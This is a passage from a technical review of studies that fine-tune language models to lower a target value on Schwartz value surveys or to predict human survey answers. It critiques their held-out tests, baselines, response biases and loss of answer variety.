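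The same problem affects studies that predict human answers. Meyer and colleagues found that models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96 on questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items, but around zero or below on balanced ones. The PVQ items that Huang and colleagues used all endorse the values they measure. A simulator could therefore match the human alpha partly because each simulated person prefers one part of the scale. Real respondents have such habits too, and a good simulator should reproduce them, but alpha alone can't show whether the simulator has the right mixture of habits and values.

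Negation is another possible cause of failure. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on judgements about legal texts, such as whether a sentence was a definition. It compared a neutral choice between two options with questions such as "Do you agree that…" and "Do you disagree that…". On the 3,394 English questions, all five models rejected the first option more often in the "agree" version than in the neutral one, by 29% to 187%. Braun concludes that models lean towards answering "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement.

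His evidence is weaker for the "disagree" question, where "no" means the model accepts the first option. A consistent model would say "no" as often as it chose the first option in the neutral version, but all five models said it less often. Llama 3.3 70B accepted the first option in 52% of neutral questions and 38% of "agree" questions, but only 8% of "disagree" questions. That looks more like difficulty with the word "disagree", or a tendency to reject whatever is proposed, than a preference for "no". Either could lower a model's rating of "I do not mind putting my safety at risk" and make a real change in the value look like a word rule.

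Meyer and colleagues also examined negation, which they say models handle unreliably. When they kept only the reverse-keyed personality statements that contain no negation, the correlations changed by at most 0.08. Negation therefore doesn't explain their main result, though it may still distort a model's answer to a particular statement.

A model may also avoid reverse-keyed statements because agreeing with them sounds bad. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that GPT-4's bias towards desirable personality scores fell from 0.81 to 0.38 points when all items were reverse-keyed.

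These controls help to identify the cause of a failure:

| Control | Example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| A pair for another value | "I look after my friends" and "I rarely think about what my friends need" | Low ratings for both suggest a general lean towards low digits |
| A reverse-keyed statement without negation | "I leave my front door unlocked at night" | If only statements with "not" fail, negation is the likely cause |
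| A negated fact about a described person | The prompt says that Ana never drinks coffee, then asks how well "Ana does not drink coffee" fits her | A low rating shows trouble with negation, since no value is involved |
| An equally unflattering statement about another value | "I do not mind letting my friends down" | A low rating may reflect reluctance to say something undesirable |
| The scale reversed for half the items | 1 means "very much like me" | A preference for a digit, whatever it means |

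Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the scale for half the items, an idea they describe as untested. In their data, reversing the scale for all items did not remove the bias.

Testers should also run the controls on the original and baseline-tuned models, because some models have trouble with reversed items before any value training. When Han and colleagues asked models how many points each answer earns under the official scoring rules, Qwen3-14B was off by an average of 0.21 points, while Llama 3.1 405B was off by 2.29, which is worse than guessing. A model that confuses the two directions when scoring answers may also confuse them when answering a survey, though the tasks are different. If the baseline-tuned model rates reverse-keyed statements about every value at 5, a 5 from the Security model is not evidence that the training worked.

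### The Deep Value Benchmark

Reverse-keyed statements test whether a model responds to a value's direction. Another way to separate a value from a surface feature is to always pair the two in the examples, then break the pairing in the test. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Value Benchmark* with descriptions of AI assistants. They combined 11 values, including Security and Conformity, with 20 pairs of preferences that they considered shallow, such as formal or informal address.

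In one trial, a fictional user chooses between AI tools for legal work. In all four examples, the user picks a tool that tries to avoid causing harm and gives frequent updates. The rejected tool corrects past mistakes and reports only when necessary. The test question swaps the reporting styles, so the harm-avoiding tool reports only when necessary and the mistake-correcting tool gives frequent updates. A model that follows the value predicts that the user will pick the harm-avoiding tool, while a model that follows the reporting style predicts the mistake-correcting tool.

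Ashkinaze and colleagues checked their material with three groups of people. The first group, of 28 people, rated whether pairs of options differed in deep values or shallow preferences. Excluding undecided ratings, they distinguished the values from the 20 selected preferences with 91% accuracy. Another 20 people learned which value a user preferred and then predicted the matching choice in 91% of 200 trials. In the third group, 21 people correctly matched descriptions to their combinations of value and preference in 98% of 210 trials.

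The main test covered nine models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families, with 5, 20 or 40 examples in the prompt (although the smallest number is four in the results and the sample trial). The models followed the value in 30% of 104,725 answers, whereas ignoring both cues would give 50%. The rates ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding examples made no difference, as one might expect, because each one supported both interpretations equally.

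Explicitly telling the models to follow the user's underlying values instead of shallow preferences raised the rate only from 30% to 33%. Asking them to reason first lowered it to 25%, and their explanations often mentioned the surface features. But when the prompt named the user's preferred value, the models chose the matching option 95% of the time. They could apparently recognise a value in a description but rarely inferred that it explained a series of choices.

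Ashkinaze and colleagues tested only learning from examples in a prompt, which leaves a model's weights unchanged. The 30% rate therefore doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning, which they leave to future work. Survey training also uses ratings instead of choices and repeats the same statements. The surface features of survey items are rarely tied to one value as perfectly as those in the benchmark.

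### A crossed design for survey fine-tuning

Testers can apply the same idea to survey items by choosing a feature that should not affect the rating, such as sentence form. In this plan, every Security statement in the training data begins with "It is important to me" and has a target rating of 1. Every statement about another value, such as Benevolence in the table, describes a plain habit and keeps its original rating, assumed here to be 5.

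| | "It is important to me…" | Plain habit |
|---|---|---|
| Security | "It is important to me to keep my door locked." (in training, rated 1) | "I lock my door even when I am at home." (test only) |
| Benevolence | "It is important to me to help my neighbours." (test only) | "I carry shopping for my neighbours." (in training, rated 5) |

The test uses new statements for all four combinations, including the two that appear in training. Each explanation then predicts a different pattern of ratings:

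| What the model learned | Security, "important" | Security, habit | Benevolence, "important" | Benevolence, habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The sentence form | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Either feature calls for a 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Only both features together call for a 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Item memorisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An ordinary held-out test would use only the first and last combinations of value and form, for which the first four explanations predict identical ratings. Their predictions differ on the other two combinations. Even if the ratings match those expected from a model that learned the value, they don't show whether it learned a rule that applies only to surveys or a broader disposition.

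Real results will probably be mixed. Let D be the average drop from the baseline-tuned model, with S or B for the value and I or H for the "important" or habit form. Then

effect of the value = ½ [(D_SI + D_SH) − (D_BI + D_BH)]

effect of the form = ½ [(D_SI + D_BI) − (D_SH + D_BH)]

If the four drops, in table order, are 4, 2.5, 1 and 0 points, the value has an effect of 2.75 points and the form an effect of 1.25. The model's ratings would then depend mainly on the value but also on how the trainers phrased it. If a plot of the individual items shows that only some ratings fell, those items may share a feature the testers overlooked.

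Three more precautions make the result easier to interpret:

1. Train another model with the forms exchanged, so that Security statements describe habits. If the first model seemed to follow the value only because habits are easier to rate, the second will show it.
2. Train a model on both forms for every value. If it lowers Security equally in both, the earlier failure came from the pairing in the training data and not from an inability to learn the value.
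3. As with any rewritten statement, keep both versions on the same side of the split.

Training the three versions of the Security model would take about nine hours at the speed Nie and colleagues report. Each version also needs a baseline-tuned model with the same mixture of sentence forms. Adding a reverse-keyed statement for each combination would also test direction, but these statements would have to stay out of the training data.

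### When the surface feature matters to people

A low score on the Deep Value Benchmark may reflect reasonable predictions. Someone who has chosen frequent updates four times may want frequent updates for their own sake, and the examples give no reason to think that avoiding harm matters more to them. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rate.

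The trial about legal tools strengthens the objection. In one of its examples, regular updates may help to prevent problems. A user who wants to avoid harm could want updates for that reason, so the supposedly shallow feature partly serves the value. The explicit instruction doesn't fully resolve this, because a model could reasonably treat openness as one of the user's underlying values.

The three checks with people don't settle the matter either, because nobody had to predict the user's choice from the examples alone, as the models did. We therefore don't know how often people would follow the value in that task. The models' rate of 30% would look ordinary if people's rate were 35%, but would be a serious failure if it were 80%.

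Survey fine-tuning can avoid much of this difficulty, because hardly anyone would care less about a locked door if the statement about it began with "It is important to me". Testers can confirm this by comparing people's ratings of both forms. The choice is harder for features that are part of a value's meaning. Obeying rules is a large part of Conformity, so a statement that doesn't mention rules, deference or restraint may no longer measure it. If a model's ratings fall only for statements that mention rules, it may have learned a narrow version of Conformity rather than a list of words. Reverse-keyed statements such as "I ignore rules that inconvenience me" can help distinguish the two, since a model that had learned only to react to words would rate them 1, while a model that had learned even the narrow version would rate them high.

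## Results when a model is trained to lower one value

Researchers taught models value profiles through arguments before anyone tried to change a model's values using ratings alone. Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) introduced the Value Injection Method in *From Values to Opinions*. The method trains a model to argue and answer like a person with given scores, from 1 to 6, on Schwartz's ten values. To build the profiles, they sorted 54,763 respondents of the European Social Survey into 100 groups of people with similar values and added the averages of 28 countries. They then trained a separate version of LLaMA-7B for each of the 128 profiles.

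### Teaching values through arguments

Kang and colleagues built two training tasks from a collection of short arguments, each labelled with the values it expresses. In the first, the model learned which arguments a person with its profile would make. It learned to begin with "I would say" if the profile's lowest score among the argument's values reached a threshold, and with "I would not say" otherwise. For example, if an argument appealed to both Security and Tradition, and the profile gave them 5 and 2, the score compared with the threshold was 2.

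In the second task, the model read an argument, named a value that the argument expresses and chose one of the PVQ's six answers. Fractional scores were randomly rounded up or down, so 5.2 became 5 in 80% of cases and 6 in the rest.

Kang and colleagues then gave the models the PVQ, a new instrument for a model trained on arguments. They measured the average squared difference between the model's scores and the target scores, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. Training on both tasks gave an error of 0.034, which corresponds to a typical miss of

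5 × √0.034 ≈ 0.9 points

on the six-point scale. The rating task alone gave 0.053 and the argument task alone 0.182. Without any fine-tuning, describing the profile and the values in a prompt gave 0.189 for the same model and 0.146 for ChatGPT.

The rating task nearly taught the survey-bound rule directly, because the model had to name a value and then give its score. Models trained on this task did well on the PVQ, which shows that they can transfer the link between a value and its score from arguments to descriptions of people. Training on the argument task alone was barely better than a prompt. A preference for certain arguments may have little effect on survey ratings, but the argument task also supplied less information. A model could learn from it that Security was below the threshold without learning whether the score was 1 or 2.

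An error of 0.034 is also hard to judge without a simple baseline. One profile that Kang and colleagues print as an example has scores between 2.1 and 4.2. A model that scored exactly 3.5 on every value would have an error of about 0.033 on that profile, as low as the best method's average. Other profiles may lie further from the middle of the scale, so this doesn't show that the method failed.

### How Nie and colleagues lowered one value

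Nie and colleagues removed the arguments and trained on nothing but ratings. They also changed one value at a time, which makes it easier to see whether an effect is specific to that value. For each target value, they set the ratings of its statements to 1, kept the original majority ratings of all the others, and trained a separate LoRA adapter, a removable set of added weights, on the resulting prompts. (They asked a language model for ten statements per facet, so the example sentence in each request probably supplied the eleventh and brought the total to 594.)

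They did this for ten values on each of three models from different developers (LLaMA3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B), which produced 30 adapters. Each model also had a baseline-tuned version.

To test an adapter, they gave it held-out statements in the templates they had used for training and read off the digit it produced. They sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at this setting the sampler squares each option's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.70 and the digit 2 a probability of 0.30 would therefore answer 1 about 84% of the time:

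0.70² / (0.70² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.84

### Ratings on held-out statements

The table shows the averages over all ten target values in the revised paper. (Its text gives 2.57 for Qwen3, a rounding difference.)

| Model | Target drop | Non-target change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 2.26 | 0.31 | 7 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 2.39 | 0.56 | 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.56 | 0.18 | 14 |

In all three models, ratings of the target value, Security, fell by more than two points on statements the model had not been trained on. The other ratings, including those of Benevolence and Stimulation, moved much less, so the models had not simply learned to prefer low digits.

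The non-target averages could still hide a large change in a single value. When Security is the target, the other nine values have 47 facets between them, and five of these belong to Conformity. If Conformity ratings fell by two points and nothing else moved, the average non-target change would be

5/47 × 2 ≈ 0.21 points

which is less than the averages for Falcon3 and LLaMA3.1. Such side effects are common with other methods. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, report that steering a model towards one value often activates others unintentionally. Nie and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the other values in the training data, and a table of all nine non-target changes for each adapter would show whether that was enough.

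The average drops in the target values also hide failures. The next table compares one large drop from the revised results with three small ones. Each figure is for one value in one model.

| Target value | Drop | Share of all statements | Held-out statements (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 3.22 | 18.5% | 20 |
| Conformity | 0.58 | 9.3% | 10 |
| Hedonism | 0.30 | 1.9% | 2 |
| Benevolence | 0.00 | 13.0% | 14 |

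A drop of 0.00 has two possible causes. The adapter may have simply memorised ratings of 1 for the Benevolence statements in its training data, without applying them to new statements, or it may never have learned the training ratings at all. Checking its ratings of the training statements would distinguish the two, because they would be near 1 in the first case and near the original ratings in the second. The training did have some effect, since all three models shifted their moral judgments in the expected direction after being trained to lower their Benevolence ratings.

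For Hedonism, the small amount of data is a plausible cause. Only 11 of the 594 statements are about pleasure, so about one training example in 54 has the new rating. Nie and colleagues used early stopping, which ends training once performance on a separate evaluation set no longer improves. If each Hedonism example starts with a loss of 3.9, as in the earlier example of an unlikely digit, all of them together add only

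3.9 / 54 ≈ 0.07

to the average loss. A rule that looks at the average could stop the training before the model has learned much about Hedonism. But a shortage of data can't explain every failure, because Benevolence has seven times as many statements as Hedonism and its drop was smaller.

### Differences within a value

The first version of the study split the ten values into 20 narrower ones and trained an adapter for each. Those runs used a LoRA rank of 128, half that of the revised paper, so the figures are not directly comparable with the newer ones, but they show that the drops can be uneven within a value.

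| Target in the first version | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, society | 3.53 | 3.50 | 3.93 |
| Security, personal | 2.23 | 1.80 | 1.32 |
| Benevolence, caring | 1.05 | 3.45 | 3.20 |
| Benevolence, dependability | 1.74 | 2.12 | 1.54 |
| Conformity, rules | 2.13 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Conformity, interpersonal | 0.02 | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| Hedonism | 1.78 | 2.31 | 1.33 |
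| Average of all 20 | 1.87 | 2.03 | 2.24 |

Ratings for the security of society fell by at least 3.5 points in every model, while those for personal security fell by 1.3 to 2.2. Shared vocabulary may explain the difference. Security of society covers only a safe country and a stable society, and statements about these probably share words such as "country" and "society". Personal security covers health, debt, neatness, comfort and belonging, which have little vocabulary in common. The same pattern would also appear if a model had learned the concept of national security well but did not associate neatness with Security.

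This finer division also made the task harder. An adapter that lowered personal security had to keep its original ratings for the security of society, so it had to treat a statement about debt differently from one about public order, and giving a 1 to everything about safety would have caused more errors. The average non-target change stayed between 0.12 and 0.21 points, which suggests that the models could mostly tell the 20 groups apart. The drops in the revised paper may be larger partly because the groups were merged, so an adapter no longer has to lower half of a value and preserve the other half.

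Training to lower Interpersonal Conformity barely changed it in Falcon3 and LLaMA3.1. Nie and colleagues describe its statements as being about politeness, such as saying please and thank you or smiling at strangers. These resemble statements about kindness, which belong to Benevolence and kept their original ratings. Each time training lowered the rating for smiling at strangers, examples about helping people may have raised it again. If so, the original models should often place the politeness statements under Benevolence when asked to sort them. This quick check would show whether the weak result comes from the model or from how Nie and colleagues divided the statements.

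### How far the test reaches

The number of test prompts for each value is a multiple of 54, which is consistent with holding out two statements per facet and putting each into 27 templates. A split by prompt would also produce multiples of 54 if it took exactly 2/11 of each value's prompts, but 2/11 is 18.2%, an odd fraction to choose. Round percentages don't fit, since 20% of the 297 Hedonism prompts would be 59 and 10% would be 30. Nie and colleagues also describe the test set as consisting of unseen value descriptions. A split by statement is therefore much more likely, but this is an inference, because the appendix mentions separate training, evaluation and test sets without listing the statements in each. Nie and colleagues say they will release the code, and a list of the held-out statements would settle the question.

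The same counts make it unlikely that any facet was missing from training. Each facet has 11 statements, which make 297 prompts when each is put into 27 templates. Six of the ten values appear to have 270 test prompts or fewer, which is too few to include a whole facet. The other four have enough test prompts to include one, but Nie and colleagues don't describe holding out any facet.

The training data therefore probably includes up to nine other statements from the same facet as each held-out statement, most of them from the same list, which a language model wrote from a single prompt.

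Reusing the training templates in the test further limits what the result shows. A model that had linked Security to the digit 1 only in these 27 wordings would still pass. Even one test template with new wording and a reversed scale would have made this explanation much less plausible.

### What the reported deviations cover

The standard deviations in the revised paper cover only repeated sampling from the same adapter, so they are very small. For the model that answers 1 in 84% of cases and 2 in the rest, a single answer has a standard deviation of about 0.36 points. The average of 540 answers would then vary between rounds by about

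0.36 / √540 ≈ 0.016 points

Nie and colleagues report a deviation of 0.01 for Universalism in Falcon3, which is about what random sampling alone would produce.

Two other sources could be much larger. One is the choice of statements. Resampling whole items would at least give an estimate of its size, but even that is of little use with only two Hedonism statements. A drop of 0.30 over 54 answers adds up to about 16 points, which could come from four answers falling from 5 to 1, possibly all to the same statement. This result therefore doesn't show whether the model generalises for Hedonism.

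The other source of variation is training. An adapter's starting weights and the order of the training examples are partly random, so two runs on identical data can produce different adapters. Each result comes from a single adapter, and sampling it three times doesn't show how a second adapter would behave. This matters most for the odd results, such as the drop of 0.00 for Benevolence, which might not recur with another random seed. Training each of the 30 adapters twice more, at three hours per run, would take about 180 hours. Repeating only the values with the smallest and largest drops would take less time and would largely show whether the results depend on the seed.

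### Memorisation, rule or disposition

The results are evidence against the simplest form of item memorisation, under which ratings of held-out statements would not drop. For Universalism in Falcon3, ratings fell by 3.22 out of a possible five points across what are probably 20 new statements. The evidence is weaker for values with few statements, and in one model the Benevolence ratings did not drop, which supports memorisation.

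Memorisation with some tolerance for rewording is harder to rule out. The copy-the-nearest predictor would probably answer 1 for most target statements and produce a larger drop than the average drop in any of the three models. Nie and colleagues don't compare their models with such a predictor, so surface similarity could account for a good part of the drops.

The survey-bound rule fits the results at least as well, because imperfect recognition of a value's statements could produce average drops of this size. It would also explain why personal security fell less than societal security.

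The ratings of individual statements would be more informative than the averages. If all the statements start at 5, a mean drop of 2.4 could mean that 60% of them fell to 1 and the rest stayed at 5, or that every statement fell to about 2.6. The first pattern would be expected if the model had learned a rule but recognised only some of the statements it covers, and copying from similar statements would look much the same. The second would suggest that the model had partly lowered the value, although a rule applied inconsistently could also produce intermediate ratings when the results are averaged over templates and samples.

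The model may also have learned a broader disposition, but the survey results don't particularly favour that explanation over a rule, because every test statement came from the same source as the training statements and was rated on the same scale. The moral judgments that Nie and colleagues collected are better suited to detecting a change outside the survey.

The trained adapters could also be given a more demanding survey test. Putting the 21 PVQ items to all 30 adapters in 27 templates would require only about 17,000 short answers and no further training. People wrote those items for another purpose, and the reversed numbering of the answers would show whether a model had merely learned to associate Security with the digit 1.

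## Results when a model is trained to predict human answers

A model trained to predict survey answers learns to do so from a question and a description of a person or group, and it doesn't need to hold the opinions it predicts. After Suh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on American polls, its predictions improved for both very liberal and very conservative Americans, although neither group was in the training data. A model that had adopted one side's values would probably have become worse at predicting the other's answers. Success on held-out questions is therefore evidence that the model has learned about people, but it is little evidence of what the model would favour when giving advice.

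To predict people's survey answers, a model only needs to learn a rule that works in surveys. Memorised answers are still a problem, because predictions are most useful for questions nobody has asked.

### Missing years and questions never asked

*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) distinguishes two tasks in predicting missing answers to the General Social Survey, which has run since 1972 but asks many questions only in some years. Retrodiction means predicting answers to a question for a year when the survey didn't ask it, such as Americans' views on same-sex marriage in the 1970s. Unasked opinion prediction is harder because the training data contains no answers to the question from any year.

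Unlike LoRA fine-tuning, their method leaves the language model unchanged. The model only turns the wording of a question into a list of numbers. A smaller trained network combines these with numbers it has learned for each respondent and each year, and returns the probability that the respondent agrees.

Kim and Lee report strong results for questions missing from one year of a survey and modest results for questions no one was ever asked. When a question is missing from one year, the network can still learn from other years how its answers relate to answers to other questions, whereas a question no one was asked is connected to the training data only by its wording. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* gives their AUC for missing years as 0.86. AUC is the chance that the network gives a random person who agreed a higher predicted probability of agreeing than a random person who disagreed,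 so guessing scores 0.5. The 0.86 measures only how well the method fills gaps in a known question, so it isn't evidence of generalisation to new items.

### New polls and another survey organisation

Suh and colleagues trained models to predict the full distribution of answers in each of 22 groups of Americans. If 30% of a group chose the first option, the loss was lowest when the model gave that option a probability of 0.30. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between predicted and human answers, where lower is better. OpinionQA comes from the same polling organisation as the training data, and the General Social Survey (GSS) comes from a different one.

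| Predictor | OpinionQA, before | OpinionQA, after | GSS, before | GSS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | .173 | .106 | .206 | .121 |
| Llama-2-13B | .170 | .102 | .196 | .113 |
| Mistral-7B | .153 | .096 | .187 | .115 |
| Llama-3-70B | .138 | .094 | .160 | .096 |
| Equal probability for every option | .178 | | .208 | |
| Resampled human answers | .031 | | .033 | |

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B was hardly better than giving every option the same probability. Fine-tuning reduced the distance on OpinionQA by 32% to 40%, depending on the model. The paper claims reductions of up to 46%, which these figures don't support. That number is close to a different quantity, the share of the gap between the original model and resampled human answers that fine-tuning closed. For Llama-2-7B this is

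(0.173 − 0.106) / (0.173 − 0.031) ≈ 47%

The fine-tuned models learned more than a typical American answer. When the researchers put the wrong education group in the prompt, the fine-tuned model's errors were larger the less that group resembled the real one. Differences between the human groups follow the same pattern. The original model's errors did not.

Some test topics were less new than others. The training data had no poll devoted to firearms, but one training poll and one test poll were both about gender and leadership. The size of the improvement doesn't closely match how new the topic was. For Llama-2-7B, the distance fell by 24% on firearms, the smallest improvement of any test poll, and by 67% on trust in science. But for Mistral-7B it fell by only 9% on privacy and surveillance, although the training data included a poll about Americans and their data. Suh and colleagues describe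 a similarity check for overlapping questions, which compares the training set with OpinionQA but doesn't cover the GSS questions.

### New questions in known and unknown countries

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, also trained models on answer distributions, but for whole countries. They used 150 World Values Survey questions and 46 countries for training, 35 questions about religion and ethics for validation, and 61 questions about politics for testing. They also held out eight African countries and a second set of countries with medium GDP. Dividing the questions by topic keeps most related questions in the same set, but the researchers describe no check for similar wording across sets.

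Their most useful control replaces the country in the prompt with a random one. If a fine-tuned model does nearly as well with the wrong country, it has learned about survey answers in general but little about the country. The scores below are 1 − JSD, so higher is better.

| Model | Test | Original model | Fine-tuned, random country | Fine-tuned, right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | New questions, training countries | .585 | .756 | .777 |
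| | Training questions, African countries | .650 | .826 | .881 |
| | New questions, African countries | .589 | .751 | .783 |
| Llama3-8B-Base | New questions, training countries | .749 | .756 | .770 |
| | Training questions, African countries | .768 | .858 with the right country, .823 with a random one | .858 |
| | New questions, African countries | .759 | .751 | .773 |

Llama3-8B-Instruct improved far more than Llama3-8B-Base on new questions, but only because it started much lower, and the two finished within 0.01 of each other. About 89% of the Instruct model's gain in the training countries remained when the prompt named a random country, compared with a third of the base model's much smaller gain. Suh and colleagues found the same convergence on OpinionQA with Llama-2-7B. The chat version started at a distance of 0.308 because it put most of its probability on one option, and ended at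 0.109, almost level with the base version. Learning to spread probability over several options improves predictions about populations, but it requires no knowledge of the new question.

The simple baselines in Cao and colleagues' study don't show how much more the models learned. Copying the answers to the most similar training question scored .381 on new questions in the training countries. A baseline described as uniform for unknown questions scored .360, which is suspiciously low. In the paper's own example, 15% of Andorrans are very interested in politics, and each of the other three options has between 27% and 29%. Giving all four options 25% would score above 0.9 on that question, even if the measure used the square root of the JSD. Few questions have such even answers, but a uniform guess should usually score much higher than .360. Without a reliable uniform baseline, it's hard to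 say how good .777 is.

The test on a separate survey, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey, is more informative because it also measures how often the model's most likely option matched the country's most common answer. For ten of the training countries, this rose from 47% to 56% after Llama3-8B-Instruct was trained. Flattening the probabilities alone can't change which option is most likely, so the model must have learned something else, though that could include being less affected by the order of the options. Its predictions still varied less between countries than people's answers do.

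### New experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give participants different texts, called conditions, and compare their answers to the same outcome questions. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 210 such experiments, with 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants. They trained models to predict each participant's answer from a demographic description, the condition and the question.

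| Held out | What the training data still contains | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole experiments | Other experiments | 26% for Qwen2.5-14B, 30% for Llama3-8B |
| Outcome questions | Other questions from the same experiment | 49% |
| Conditions | Other conditions from the same experiment | 71% |

For whole experiments, the percentage is the reduction in Wasserstein distance compared with the original model. The fine-tuned models' answers were also 12% to 13% closer to human answers than GPT-4o's were. Holding out whole experiments is the strongest of the three tests because it removes all their conditions and questions from training.

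The much larger gain on new conditions should be compared with a different baseline. Suppose one group reads a worrying headline about savings, another reads a neutral one, and both then rate their worry about the economy. A model trained on the neutral group's answers has already seen how people answer that question. If the worrying headline changes answers only slightly, copying the neutral group's answer distribution would give a nearly correct prediction but miss the effect the experiment was meant to find. A fair test would compare the fine-tuned model with this copy and check whether the model predicts the difference between the groups.

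Percentage gains also depend heavily on the starting point. Kolluri and colleagues give typical distances of about 0.2 for a uniform guess and about 0.1 for resampled human answers, so going from the first to the second would be an improvement of only 50%. If similar limits apply to the test on new conditions, a gain of 71% means that the original model was much worse than a uniform guess.

The study compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Here, the preferred answer was the participant's own, and the other was a different answer given by someone else. Supervised fine-tuning was best at matching the distributions of answers, while DPO was best at predicting individual answers.

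### Higher accuracy and less variety

Ziaei's *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (September 2026) shows that accuracy alone can be misleading. Ziaei used 100,000 respondent–question pairs from 15 World Values Survey questions for training, and 10,000 pairs from six other questions in the same twelve countries for testing. The Wasserstein distance is measured in points on the answer scale.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Spread retention | Wasserstein distance |
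|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, original | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, supervised fine-tuning | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, DPO | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Tulu 3 70B, original | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Most common answer to each question | 52.6% | 0 | not reported |
| Most common answer in each country | 63.2% | 0 | not reported |

DPO raised Qwen's accuracy by 14.6 points, but only to 0.4 points above a baseline that predicts each question's most common answer for everyone. Tulu did better than that baseline but worse than one that also uses the respondent's country. Both baselines use human answers to the test questions, as any baseline of this kind does, and Ziaei scored the country baseline on the same answers she used to build it. Even so, the comparison shows that 53% accuracy is not evidence of insight into individuals.

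Two of the six questions account for about nine tenths of Qwen's total gain in accuracy with DPO. Its accuracy rose from 9.9% to 47.6% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and from 18.5% to 62.8% on whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. Both questions use the same ten-point scale and nearly the same wording as a training question about divorce. On the other four questions, changes in accuracy ranged from −1.1 to +4.7 percentage points. The model may mostly have learned how people use one kind of scale.

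The question about wife-beating, Q189, also shows the loss of variety most clearly. After survey training, Tulu answered 1, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 respondents in the eleven countries where the survey asked it. This matched the answers of 79% of respondents, but the average human answer was 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. When a model always answers 1, its Wasserstein distance from the human answers is their average minus 1, which is 2.44 for Kenya.

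Ziaei suggests that the model learned the socially desirable answer. It may also have been making its best guess for each person, since 1 is the most common answer and the respondent descriptions give little indication of who will choose something else. Survey training isn't necessary for this result, since GPT-4o gave the same answer to everyone without it. Survey training also doesn't always produce this result, since Qwen kept the full human spread on this question after DPO, though with lower accuracy.

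### Where the spread goes

Tulu's answers had lost much of their variety before survey training began. Tulu is built on Llama 3.1 70B, whose base version had a spread retention of 1.22, meaning its answers varied more than people's. The first stage of general instruction training cut this to 0.59 and added only 0.9 points of accuracy. The next stage, which used DPO, raised it to 0.64. Survey training started from that version and lowered it to 0.50. The base version also had the lowest Wasserstein distance in the study, 0.52, without any survey training.

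The loss of spread varied by country. After survey training, Tulu kept 70% to 87% of the spread of human answers in Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, but only 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. Survey training widened an existing gap between the Western countries and the rest.

DPO's loss function helps to explain why a model becomes so certain. Suppose 60% of people with the same description answer yes and 40% answer no. Supervised fine-tuning has its lowest loss when the model gives yes a probability of 0.60. For DPO, the lowest loss is at

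new odds of yes = original odds × (0.60 / 0.40)^(1/β)

where β is a setting that controls how far the model may move from its original answers. Ziaei used β = 0.05, so the exponent is 20 and the odds would grow by a factor of about 3,300. Real training may stop well before that point, but it pushes a modest majority towards near certainty. This fits the finding that randomly sampling Tulu's answers at a temperature of 1, instead of always taking the most likely one, changed only 3.7% of them and raised spread retention from 0.50 to 0.51.

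Another explanation in the paper is that the loss used in supervised fine-tuning leads a model to predict the average answer. A squared-error loss does this, but the usual loss for language models is lowest when the probability of each answer matches its actual frequency. A model trained that way could therefore reproduce the spread of human answers if testers sampled from its probabilities. The main results always use the most likely answer, and the temperature test covered only the DPO models, so some of the supervised model's missing spread may come from how its answers were selected.

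Reinforcement learning didn't solve the problem. Ziaei rewarded Qwen for each answer in proportion to how common it was among people in the same country, with the most common answer earning 1. If 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, the rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Answering in human proportions earns 0.76 on average, while always answering A earns 1. The reward therefore favours always giving the most common answer, and spread retention fell to 0.21.

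A spread retention of 1 is also the wrong target for a model that must give one best answer per person. Ziaei estimated that a perfect predictor of the average answer for each description would retain only 0.31 of the spread, because people with identical descriptions disagree. Tulu retains less spread than the estimate for the same country in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya. That may mean it doesn't use information in the descriptions, but the comparison isn't exact because the estimates are based on average answers rather than most likely answers. If 60% of one group and 90% of another answer 1, their averages probably differ, but the most likely answer is 1 for both.

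All these results are fragile because they rest on only six test questions. The 95% interval for Tulu's accuracy runs from 52.0% to 63.8%, which includes the 52.6% achieved by always predicting the most common answer. The interval was computed by resampling 71 combinations of country and question as though they were independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty about new questions. None of the six questions is about economics, and two overlap with the respondent descriptions, as explained in the section on held-out items.

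### Predicting a person from their other answers

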